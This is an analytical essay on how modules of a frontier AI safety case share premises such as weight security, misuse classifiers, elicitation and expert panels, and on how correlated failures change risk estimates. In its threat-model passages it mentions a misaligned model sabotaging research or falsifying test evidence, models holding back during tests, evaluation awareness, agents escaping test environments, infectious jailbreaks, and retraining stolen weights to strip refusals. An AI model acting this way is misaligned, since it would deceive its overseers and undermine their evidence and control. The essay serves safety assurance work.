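# Shared safeguards and common assumptions across the modules of an AI safety case

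## Safety case modules and the premises they share

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Earlier, ensuring safety in sectors such as energy and transport had mostly meant following fixed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a developer could obey every rule without thinking hard about the safety of the whole system (Buhl, Sett et al., *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). With a safety case, the system instead counts as unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe enough. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and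 a board or a regulator then decides.

AI developers became interested in safety cases around 2024, and the practice is still incomplete. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI treats them as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the absence of safety evidence before release among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI. Buhl and colleagues cite critics in older industries who think safety cases give a false sense of assurance. They also admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

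The safety case for a general-purpose AI model is often divided into modules, each supporting one claim, usually that one kind of harm is sufficiently unlikely. One module might deal with biological weapons and another with hacking. Modules that look like separate arguments can still depend on the same lock, filter or test, and then a single failure weakens several of them.

### What a safety case contains

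*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out in detail the parts of a module for hacking. The top-level claims, or statements about the world, are broad, for instance that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Those at the bottom are narrow enough to check, for instance that the system did no better than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks about finding software flaws. The evidence for the narrow claims can be a test result, a development log or an expert's opinion.

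An argument is the reasoning that connects one level with the next. Goemans and colleagues rely mainly on two kinds. Decomposition breaks a claim into smaller ones, which must leave out nothing important. Substitution replaces a claim that can't be tested directly with one that can, and it works only if the test resembles the real situation. Each condition is an assumption, which Goemans and colleagues record beside the argument in their template as a "side-claim". A safety case is flawed if it leaves the argument out. Feakins and colleagues object that one claim in this template, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, is supported by evidence but lacks reasoning to explain why that evidence is enough.

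A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or step in an argument. For example, if the testers gave the model no tools for searching code, its poor score may reflect the test more than the model's ability. Writing defeaters down shows reviewers where the case could fail.

In what follows, a premise is anything a module needs to be true: that a safeguard works, that an assumption holds, or that a piece of evidence is sound. Safety cases tend to list these under different headings. A sketch by Buhl and colleagues puts an AI assistant that watches for misuse under the system description, the effectiveness of safeguards under assumptions, and test reports under evidence. The same premise could therefore appear under different headings in different modules.

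### Why developers argue one kind of harm at a time

Engineers can find many of a reactor's hazards by asking how its one job might go wrong. A general-purpose model drafts letters, repairs software and answers chemistry questions for anyone with an account. Because it has no single purpose, its developers start from a list of harms. Traditional safety cases also rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which generative AI lacks, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) describe the same problem when safety engineers put general-purpose AI into clinical assistants or cars, where the component can be too complex for methods made for a specific context.

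There are also practical reasons to divide a safety case by type of harm. Each type has its own attackers, tests and specialists, and some are better understood than others. Goemans and colleagues chose hacking for their safety case template because researchers already understood its near-term risk fairly well. They thought a single argument covering every risk over a system's whole life was not feasible in 2024, and offered their template as a building block for one.

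In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the top-level claim that the system is safe to deploy splits into one safety case per risk domain, such as cyber misuse, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. A side-claim states that the list covers all major domains and that the risks, each acceptable alone, remain acceptable in total. Whether the modules could fail together directly affects the second half of that claim. Goemans and colleagues placed the side-claim outside the scope of their template and expected developers to support it with third-party assessments and standard hazard analyses.

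Company policy has a similar structure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four capability thresholds: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the matching harm will not follow. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is built from eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. The section also lists limitations that resemble defeaters, such as the possibility that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

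Incidents in one of these domains can change the conclusion in another. The policy has no threshold for cyber misuse, but Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that cybersecurity incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

Some safety engineers doubt that a safety case should be split at all. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers who propose a separate "pretraining safety case" give up the method's chief strength, a view of the system as a whole. They are objecting to a split by stage of development, but the same concern applies to a split by harm. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from a group at the University of York, offers a whole-system approach as the alternative. But giving up modules would be a serious loss while nobody can yet write the single argument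 that would replace them. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) keeps the modules and defines the assurance case to include the interfaces between them. These interfaces are the natural place to record that two modules depend on the same safeguard or assumption.

### Three modules and four premises

Suppose a developer wants to offer a general-purpose model to paying customers over the internet while keeping the weights (the model's trained parameters) on its own servers. The safety case has three modules, each meant to show that one kind of harm is sufficiently unlikely. Module B covers the model helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, module C covers it helping with a serious cyberattack, and module M covers harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative, such as sabotaging the company's research.

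| Premise | Module B: biological misuse | Module C: cyber misuse | Module M: misaligned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security keeps the model from thieves | yes | yes | yes |
| Misuse classifiers block harmful requests | yes | yes | no |
| Elicitation brings out the most the model can do | yes | yes | yes |
| The expert panel judges soundly | yes | no | yes |

All three modules depend on weight security. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing, which undoes modules B and C. Theft also weakens module M because the developer can monitor and restrain the model only on machines it controls. Anthropic's misalignment section lists weight security among the measures that block harmful behaviour.

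Misuse classifiers are separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. They matter to modules B and C, where the danger begins with a person's request. Module M may involve no such request, so the developer relies on other monitoring.

Elicitation is the use of methods such as extra training, better prompts or more attempts to find the most a model can do under test. Modules B and C need it to establish how much help the model could give, and so how strong the classifiers must be. Module M needs it to show that the model could not commit subtle sabotage unnoticed.

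The panel is a group of outside experts. For module B, they judge whether good answers to laboratory questions amount to real help with a weapon. For module M, they judge whether the developer has thought of the main ways a model could cause harm. Module C has no panel because its tests can largely be scored without expert judgment, by checking whether the model broke into the practice system. This is a simplification, since Goemans and colleagues expect developers to consult experts when choosing which cyberattacks to worry about, and a real module C would probably need a panel too.

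The safety case has four distinct supports, but because the modules share them, someone reading one module at a time would count ten: four under B and three each under C and M. Real modules would also have premises of their own, such as code review for module M, which the table omits because no other module depends on them.

### Why arithmetic does not belong in the table

The definition of a premise is so broad that a table of every shared premise would be useless. The table would have to include arithmetic, which all three modules rely on because every test score in them is a sum, along with the laws of physics and the reliability of written English.

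It is better to track only the shared premises that have a real chance of being false. Narrowing the definition of a shared premise to exclude arithmetic would be wrong, because the modules do depend on it. Sharing matters because one false premise could undermine several modules at once, and a premise that cannot realistically fail adds nothing to that risk. Listing arithmetic would also give developers nothing to act on, because they have no alternative to it.

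How much doubt about a premise is acceptable depends on how much safety the developer claims. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a risk becomes unacceptable at one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. If a premise has one chance in a thousand of being false, and its failure would cause such an event with a probability of one in a thousand per year, that premise alone contributes a risk of one in a million per year, ten times the limit. A developer who claimed only that the risk was "low" might reasonably ignore that contribution.

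A rough practical test of whether a premise belongs in the table is whether anyone can write down a defeater for it. For weight security, an employee with broad access could copy the files. For elicitation, the model might hold back during tests. Nobody has a comparable reason to doubt addition. But if one script scores the tests for all three modules, a bug in it could lower every score, so "the script computes the scores correctly" belongs in the table. The test favours failures that people have already imagined, so a premise with no known defeater should be trusted only provisionally.

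### Safeguard failures and evidence failures

A failed safeguard increases risk whether or not the developer knows about the failure. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on exchanges with its contractors for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A contractor with bad intentions would have faced one fewer barrier during that time.

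Suppose the developer in the example discovers that its testers used weak prompts. The model's capabilities have not changed, but the developer has lost its reason to believe that the model can do no more than the tests showed. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* separates the real world, the knowledge recorded in the assurance case, and the decisions that rely on that knowledge. Failed evidence first weakens the knowledge, then affects the world through decisions, such as a developer's choice of lighter safeguards because of a low test score.

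In the running example, weight security and the classifiers are safeguards, while elicitation and the panel supply evidence. Sharing a safeguard across modules has different consequences from sharing a source of evidence. Stolen weights raise the danger of several harms at once. A discredited elicitation method leaves modules B, C and M unproven, though the model may still be harmless in all three areas. A safeguard's failure can also invalidate evidence. If the classifiers do not screen all traffic, some protection is missing and any statement in module B that they do is wrong.

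### Common causes and cascades

Two modules can fail together because a single cause affects each of them directly, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Stan reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) that Anthropic's models reached the open internet in four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. None of these failures depended on an earlier one, so the tests' shared origin is the obvious place to look for an explanation.

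In a cascade, by contrast, one failure causes the next. An example is the infectious jailbreak, described in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and an infectious one also makes the model pass the same input on to other models.

The modules in the example could fail through a shared cause or a cascade. A theft of the model's weights would directly undermine modules B, C and M. A cascade could occur if module M is wrong and the model does act against its developer. The model might then falsify the test results that module B relies on, so B would fail because M did. Anthropic addresses a similar risk in its policy, asking developers whose AI systems do much of the safety research to consider that those systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence.

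A cascade can be stopped by preventing one failure from causing the next. To do this, Clymer and colleagues suggest monitoring the communication between AI systems and quarantining those that misbehave. Failures with a common cause do not trigger one another, so a developer has to make the cause less likely or make the modules depend on different safeguards or assumptions. Extra layers of protection do not help if the same event defeats them all. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that in the extreme case, ten safety techniques whose failures are perfectly correlated protect no better than one.

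### Declared and hidden sharing

A shared premise is declared if the written safety case shows that several modules depend on it, and hidden if it does not. Modules B and C might both refer to one section on weight security, so any reader could see how a theft would affect each. The premise would be hidden if module B cited "results from biology red-teaming" and module M cited "an assessment of covert capabilities", when one team had produced both with the same recipe for extra training. This could happen without anyone concealing anything, because two groups of authors might describe the same work in the terms of their own fields.

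In Anthropic's table of thresholds, the phrase "theft of model weights" occurs in three of the four rows. The three arguments all need protection against this theft, but each row states the need separately. The required standard also varies from row to row, so the same security could be good enough for one argument and too weak for another.

Reviewing sections separately makes their shared premises harder to spot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined a single section for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed about two weeks later. Dividing the work this way lets reviewers examine each section in depth, but someone also has to be assigned to look for premises the sections share.

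The 2024 report by Clymer and colleagues, among the earliest detailed proposals for AI safety cases, contains a simple device for declaring shared premises. It sets out six steps:

1. Define the whole collection of AI systems, software and people, and the decision to deploy it.
2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes.
3. Justify the assumptions about the deployment setting.
4. Divide the whole into subsystems.
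5. Assess the risk from each subsystem acting alone.
6. Assess the risk from subsystems acting together.

The developer justifies the deployment assumptions in step three, before dividing anything, so every later part of the argument can rely on them. An auditor can check the assumptions in one place, and a correction there applies to every part that depends on them. An error spreads just as widely, but the document shows which parts it affects.

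Clymer and colleagues give three examples of such assumptions. The first is that the weights are secure from human actors. The second is that companies permitted to fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes) will follow the terms of service. The third, a more exact version of the first, is that outsiders will not steal the weights without meaningful help from AI systems. Clymer and colleagues propose that third-party auditors test this third assumption by attacking the developer's defences.

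The list covers one of the four premises in the table above. It omits the fine-tuning assumption because the imagined developer does not let customers retrain its model. If it did, B and C would both need that assumption. The list omits classifiers because step three admits only claims that do not depend on how AI systems behave, and a classifier is an AI system. Clymer and colleagues deal with the classifier later, as part of the subsystem it monitors. Elicitation and the skill of the red team, the people who look for ways to misuse the model, each appear as a line in their standard argument that a model is incapable of causing harm. The red team's skill is the closest thing in the report to the judgement of an expert panel. A developer who used that argument for three harms would write both lines three times, and nothing in the six steps would prompt a reader to ask whether they relied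 on the same people and methods each time.

The exact version of the weight-security assumption also excludes theft by insiders and theft with an AI system's help. The developer must rule out the second in the later steps. That omission looked small in 2024, because Clymer and colleagues thought the models of the day were very likely incapable of anything close to copying their own weights out of a company. By November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. A developer who states the assumption today has to consider whether its own model could help the thief, and that question belongs to modules C and M.

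## How one failed premise changes the odds across modules

Suppose, for illustration, that modules B, C and M each have a 5% chance of failing, meaning that the claim the module supports is false. Even a developer who knew that figure exactly could not calculate from it alone how often several modules fail together, because that depends on whether they fail for the same reasons.

### The same failure rate with and without sharing

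Two failures are independent if learning about one leaves the chance of the other unchanged. The probabilities of independent events multiply. If the three modules are independent, they all hold with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, so at least one fails with probability 14.3%. All three fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125% (one in 8,000).

Now suppose the three modules share a premise, weight security, which has a 4% chance of being false, and that a theft of the weights defeats all three. Each module still has a 5% chance of failing, so the rest of that chance must come from private causes, which affect only one module. A module holds only if the weights stay safe and no private cause occurs. If q is the chance of a private failure, then 0.96 × (1 − q) = 0.95, which gives q = 1.04%. This is slightly more than the 1% that subtraction would give, because a theft and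 a private failure sometimes happen together.

The probability that at least one module fails is now 1 − 0.96 × (1 − q)³, or 7.0%, about half the figure for independent modules. The probability that all three fail is 4.0%, 320 times the figure for independent modules. Nearly all of that 4.0% comes from theft, since three private failures at once add only about one chance in a million.

| Modules that fail | Independent modules | Modules sharing a premise |
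|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 93.0% |
| Exactly one | 13.5% | 2.9% |
| Exactly two | 0.71% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 4.0% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The expected number of failures is three times 5% in both columns, because expected values add whether or not the failures are linked. Across a hundred developers with safety cases like this one, about fifteen modules would fail either way. Those failures would be spread over about fourteen developers if the modules were independent, nearly all with only one failed module, but over seven developers if the modules shared the premise, four of whom would have all three fail.

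The example is pessimistic in one respect, because a real theft might not defeat every module. Suppose instead that the shared premise has an 8% chance of being false and that, if it is false, each module independently has a 50% chance of being defeated. Each module still has a 5% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all three fail together is now 1.0%. That is a quarter of the earlier figure but still about 80 times the figure for independent modules.

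### When it matters that failures arrive together

If every failure did the same fixed amount of damage, a developer who cared only about average damage could ignore whether modules share a premise. Sharing even makes the safety case as a whole more likely to be true, since all its modules hold with probability 93.0% instead of 85.7%. A company that would withdraw its model after any failure would therefore have to do so half as often. A reviewer who asked only for the probability that the whole case is true would reward developers for resting every module on a single premise.

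The advantage disappears when harms make each other worse. A cyberattack on hospitals, for example, does more damage during an epidemic than in an ordinary week. Suppose one failed module causes one unit of damage, two cause four units and three cause nine. The expected damage is then 0.165 units for independent modules and 0.39 units for modules that share the premise, although the expected number of failures is the same in both cases.

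A shared premise also makes backups less reliable. The developer might count on the monitoring in module M to catch a hacker who gets past the classifiers in module C. The probability that both modules fail is 0.25% if they are independent, but 4.0%, sixteen times as high, with the shared premise, because a theft bypasses both the classifiers and the monitoring.

Limited capacity to respond has a similar effect. If the people who would investigate an incident, repair the system and warn the authorities can deal with only one failed module at a time, the relevant figure is the chance that two or more fail, which is 0.7% for independent modules and 4.0% with the shared premise. If any of these conditions applies, an average alone can't support the side-claim by Goemans and colleagues that the risks are acceptable in total.

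### Updating on one observed failure

Suppose the developer learns that module C has failed but doesn't yet know why. If the modules are independent, module B still has a 5% chance of having failed. If they share the premise, that chance rises to 80.2%. Theft accounts for four of the five percentage points in C's failure probability, so there is an 80% chance that the weights have been stolen, in which case B has failed too. The exact figure of 80.2% is the probability that both fail (0.04 + 0.96 × q², or 4.01%) divided by the probability that C fails (5%). If B and C have both failed, the chance that M has also failed is 99.7%.

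The cause of the first failure therefore matters as much as the failure itself. Investigators might trace it to a cause that affects only that module, such as a gap in the rules for spotting requests to write malware. If they have not yet checked the weights, B's chance of failure returns to 5%, since a gap in the rules is no evidence for or against a theft. If they then confirm that the weights are safe, B's chance of failure drops to 1.04%. Checking the shared premise first is efficient because one investigation resolves most of the doubt about every module that depends on it.

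Nuclear regulators make the same kind of update. Safety systems in a reactor contain redundant components, such as several emergency generators when one would be enough. When one fails because of poor work by the plant's operator, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raise the probability that the others will fail from the same cause. According to the NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), this increase is often a substantial part of the risk they assign to the event.

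Nuclear plant operators have spent considerable resources disputing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) method. Many tested the surviving equipment and found that it worked, or pointed to differences between small parts. Even if the equipment passes a test, the NRC does not lower its estimate of the probability that it would fail too. The NRC looks for the cause more in how people run the plant, such as a poor maintenance process, than in the part that broke. It acknowledges that its method can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

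This strictness is compatible with the example, in which proof that module B holds would also prove that nobody had stolen the weights, because a passed test is weaker than such proof. A generator that starts today may have had the same bad maintenance as the one that failed. Likewise, a developer that finds no sign of biological misuse after a serious hacking incident has not shown that the weights are safe, since a thief may not have used them for that purpose yet.

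### The beta factor

Engineers summarise this kind of sharing with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failure probability that comes from causes it has in common with others. In the example, it is 4% divided by 5%, or 0.8. A beta factor of 0 means the modules are independent, and 1 means they always fail together.

Much smaller values of beta still have a large effect. If beta is 0.1, the shared premise fails with probability 0.5% and each module has a private failure probability of 4.52%. All three modules then fail with probability 0.51%, about 41 times the figure under independence. Yet the chance that at least one fails is 13.4%, close to the 14.3% for independent modules. A developer who counted only how often at least one module failed would have trouble telling the two situations apart.

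The multiple is so large because independent triple failures are so rare. If each module fails with probability p, the shared cause contributes about beta × p to the chance of triple failure. If failures were independent, that chance would be p³. The ratio is roughly beta divided by p², or 40 in this case. If the developer improved each module until it failed only 1% of the time and left beta at 0.1, the ratio would rise to about 1,000. Triple failure would become less likely, but a calculation that assumed independence would underestimate it by a larger factor. A small amount of overlooked sharing therefore causes the largest proportional errors for developers who claim very low risks.

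A single beta factor assumes that a common cause defeats every component in the group, but in the example the misuse classifiers support only modules B and C, and the expert panel only B and M. The NRC's handbook for its risk analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), covers the beta factor and more detailed methods, including the alpha-factor model, which the NRC uses for its own common-cause calculations. That model assigns separate fractions to events that defeat one component, two components and so on. Plant operators can estimate these fractions from decades of records on pumps, valves and generators. For AI safety cases, the beta factor is for now more useful as a way to test how much sharing there could be before a conclusion no longer holds than as an estimate.

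### Confidence that every claim holds

So far the 5% has been an assumption. In a real safety case, someone has to judge how likely each claim is to be true and then combine the judgements. Bloomfield and Rushby set out several ways of doing this in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). Assurance 2.0 is their method of building and checking safety cases. They treat confidence in a claim as the subjective probability that it is true, and doubt as one minus confidence.

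Two older formulas apply when a conclusion needs every one of its supporting claims. The product rule multiplies the confidence in the first claim by the confidence in the second, given that the first is true. If the claims are independent, the rule simply multiplies the separate confidence in each. The sum of doubts is more cautious because it adds the doubts about all the claims and treats the total as the upper limit on doubt about the conclusion.

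The sum of doubts is one of the Fréchet bounds, which limit the probability of a combination of events when nobody knows how they are related. The probability that several claims are all true can't be higher than the confidence in the weakest of them, or lower than one minus the sum of the doubts. For three modules at 95% each, the limits are 85% and 95%. The probability that all three claims are true is 85.7% if the modules are independent, near the bottom of that range, and 93.0% if they have the shared premise, near the top.

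The bounds leave a range of only ten percentage points for the safety case as a whole. Applied to failures instead of successes, the same bounds allow the chance that all three modules fail to be anything from 0 to 5%. A developer can therefore have a fairly precise figure for the whole case and still have almost no idea how likely all three modules are to fail together.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the product and the sum of doubts to a small piece of the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues. The piece claims that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days, with one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. They needed seven numbers: one for the evidence behind each of the three steps, one for the side-claim attached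 to each step, and one for the side-claim that joins the steps.

With made-up confidence values between 60% and 90% for the seven components, the product was about 17%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the cautious formula, which subtracts their sum from 100%, left no confidence. Barrett and colleagues then asked how much confidence each component would need for this small piece of the safety case to reach 95%. If all seven deserve equal confidence p, the cautious formula requires 7p − 6 = 0.95 and the product requires p⁷ = 0.95. Both give a p of about 99.3%. They thought developers would find that extremely difficult to reach for any of the claims, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components.

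The 99.3% figure depends on how the failures are related. If they all had one cause, 95% confidence in each component would be enough, because the components would all work or all fail. Some sharing is likely, since Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget, staff and research might support detection, revision and shutdown. The target would then be easier to reach than their calculation suggests, but everything would depend on that one budget or team.

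Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example and concluded that multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives the exact result here, because each step is worded to follow from the one before. For instance, the safety case has to be revised within five days of detecting an attack. Their conclusion holds only if whoever supplied the probabilities estimated each one assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. Someone who rated the three steps separately would miss anything that a well-run detection team suggests about the people responsible for the shutdown.

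The sum of doubts is exact when failures are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can happen together. Barrett and colleagues incorrectly write that it is exact when failures are independent. For three independent modules, the doubts add up to 15%, while the true chance of at least one failure is 14.3%. The sum is too high because it counts a double failure twice and a triple failure three times. Barrett and colleagues also list independence as an assumption behind using the sum as an upper bound, but the bound holds however the failures are related, so it is one of the few figures a developer can still rely on after discovering a hidden dependency.

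### Choosing a formula

Adding a claim to an argument always lowers the result of both older formulas, unless the claim is certain. A thorough safety case can therefore score worse than a sketchy one. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either formula for general use and instead choose a calculation according to why the argument has several parts. They illustrate the options with three claims that deserve 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

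| Relation between the three claims | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relationship unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | at least 55% |
| All needed, independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61.2% |
| All needed, each judged given the ones before | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the risk | average of the three | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, complete overlap | highest of the three | 90% |
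| Each supports the whole conclusion, independent | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

The same three judgements can yield anything from 55% to 99.7%, so the choice of formula can matter more than the judgements themselves.

Modules B, C and M each deal with a different hazard. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby take an average in which each part is weighted by its share of the total risk. Three modules at 95% then average 95% whether or not they share a premise, because the average, like the expected number of failures, doesn't depend on whether failures happen together.

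Bloomfield and Rushby allow for joint failures. Their example with two hazards needs three parts: one for the first hazard alone (60% of the risk, 90% confidence), one for the second alone (30% of the risk, 95% confidence), and one for the remaining cases, including both at once (10% of the risk, 80% confidence). Weighted by risk, the average confidence is 90.5%. A safety case divided into modules B, C and M has no equivalent of the third part unless the developer adds one.

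Another weakness of the average is that it stays high when nineteen claims are strong and one is very weak. Two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, raised this problem in 2016 when they tested twelve methods of calculating confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should reject the weak claim on logical grounds before anyone calculates the average. That works if reviewers can recognise the weak claim, but a shared premise that nobody has examined may not look weak.

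### When two arguments support the same claim

A developer can also give two arguments, or legs, for one claim, so that each removes doubts the other leaves. Module B could cite both laboratory test scores and the panel's opinion as evidence that the model offers little help with a weapon. The combined confidence is the sum of the confidence from each leg alone, minus the part both cover, so the benefit shrinks as the overlap grows.

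Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if each of two legs alone deserves 49% confidence, the combined confidence is 74% if the legs are independent. Without independence, it could range from 49%, if both legs remove exactly the same doubts, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones. These limits are again Fréchet bounds, here for the case where either leg could remove a given doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a second example with stronger legs. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that should never run, and automated analysis of the program gives 90%. If the legs are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. They then suppose the developer is only 90% confident that the legs are diverse and independent enough. They multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which they take to show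 that diversity adds little when independence is in doubt.

The result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so on this calculation the developer would do better to drop the second leg. The multiplication gives too low a figure because it treats a failure of independence as the loss of both legs. Even if the legs overlap completely, the developer can still rely on the stronger one. Elsewhere in the same report, Bloomfield and Rushby estimate risk by considering both the outcome if an argument is right and the outcome if it is wrong. Applied here, that approach gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

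The higher figure assumes that testing still deserves 95% confidence after the developer discovers the overlap, which isn't always true. If both legs turn out to depend on the same faulty document, the discovery also undermines confidence in testing, and the answer moves back towards 89.5%. The lower figure is therefore reasonable as a worst case, but it shouldn't be used as the best estimate.

Littlewood and Wright (2007) analysed a shared doubt of this kind in detail in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. In their example, two legs of argument support the claim that a piece of safety software fails less than once in a thousand uses. One leg consists of thousands of tests without a failure, and it relies on an oracle, the means of deciding whether each result is correct. The other is a formal verification that the software matches its specification.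 Either leg can mislead, because a bad oracle overlooks failures and verification against a wrong specification can approve bad software. The two weaknesses are probably related, because doubt about the specification is also a reason to doubt the oracle.

Littlewood and Wright represented these relationships in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which uncertain facts depend on which others and gives their probabilities. In one calculation, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the two legs together leave a doubt of 0.022%. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, the doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, even though the specification is equally reliable in both cases.

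In a less extreme example, the specification and the oracle are each 80% likely to be right, and their errors tend to coincide. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 12%, testing alone leaves 7.4%, and the two together leave 6.2%. The second leg helps, but far less than it would if the two doubts were independent, in which case multiplying them would give a combined doubt of 0.9%.

Littlewood and Wright also give a more encouraging example, in which either leg alone leaves a doubt of 12% and the two together leave 4.5%. They again describe the link between errors in the specification and the oracle as positive, but their probabilities make it negative. The specification and the oracle are both wrong in 10% of cases, compared with 17.5% if their errors were independent. With a positive link of equal strength, their formula leaves a doubt of about 9%. The large improvement therefore comes from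 a case in which each leg is less likely to be wrong when the other is wrong.

Two arguments together can justify less confidence than the stronger one alone, whereas a hardware system that works as long as either of two components works is never less reliable than its better component. In another example by Littlewood and Wright, an expert begins with 80% confidence in the software. Successful verification alone would raise that to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. Both results together raise it to only 96.7%, so adding successful verification to the testing makes the expert less confident.

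The reason is that a pass can be evidence of a wrong specification. This expert is almost certain that the specification is correct but gives the software only about a 1% chance of being flawless. Flawed software almost never passes a check against a correct specification, whereas Littlewood and Wright assume that any software passes against a wrong one. A pass is therefore more than a hundred times as likely if the specification is wrong, and it raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.03% to nearly 4%. In this example, a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, so the clean test record loses much of its value as evidence.

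AI developers can face the same ambiguity when a red team finds no way past a new classifier. The classifier may be excellent, or the red team may be weak. The more surprising the classifier's success, the more seriously the developer should consider that the red team is weak. If the same red team also tested the model for another module, the same doubt applies to that module's results.

Nobody knows how often this happens in practice. Littlewood and Wright found the example by numerical search, admit that some of the expert's beliefs look unrealistic, and take no position on whether real experts would reach such a result. They could not find a case of the opposite kind, in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowers confidence. They are more definite that people should not assume independence, which earlier studies of separately written programs had found hard to achieve.

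Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building a network of this kind for claims with complicated dependencies, then changing its values to see which relationships matter most. They warn that software can't generate a suitable network from a written safety case, because the case doesn't include how its claims depend on one another. Someone who knows the system has to add that information.

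## Weight security as a premise of several modules

So far the example has assumed that theft of the weights defeats modules B, C and M together. This is nearly right for the two misuse modules, B and C, provided their arguments rely on safeguards, but it is too simple for module M.

### Why theft removes the misuse safeguards

Most safeguards against misuse run outside the model. Classifiers screen traffic that passes through the developer's servers, account bans work only on people who need an account, and usage monitoring needs logs. In its notes on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes stricter refusals for accounts it considers higher risk and closer monitoring of high-risk users. OpenAI trained the stricter setting into the model, but something outside the model still has to flag the user, and someone running a stolen copy has no account to flag.

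Much of a product's safety can lie outside the weights, as with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the two have identical weights. Fable 5 is open to the public because its classifiers block more, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, without any classifiers.

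Refusal training is the exception, because its effects are stored in the weights. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk a model into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests measure resistance to prompts, but someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to refuse less. Developers do this themselves. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes Claude Gov, a version of Claude with further training for national security customers, partly so that it refuses less. Anthropic has better engineers and data than most thieves, but a thief only has to remove the model's habit of refusing and can keep trying unobserved.

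The loss is also permanent. A developer can cut off access to a model it hosts, but it cannot switch off a stolen copy. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, and they never had the weights. If the weights were stolen, modules B and C could no longer rely on their filters or on the developer's promise to repair a safeguard once someone finds a way around it.

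### Thieves, costs and free alternatives

The chapter on known chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report is about individuals and small groups with limited resources, who are unlikely to steal the weights themselves. A state that could steal them may well employ its own weapons scientists and so not need the model's help. This means theft threatens module B less than the bare argument implies, but only if the thief keeps the model private. A thief could also sell, publish or lose the weights. Module B therefore has to show that theft is unlikely or that the copy would not spread, and the second is very hard to support with evidence.

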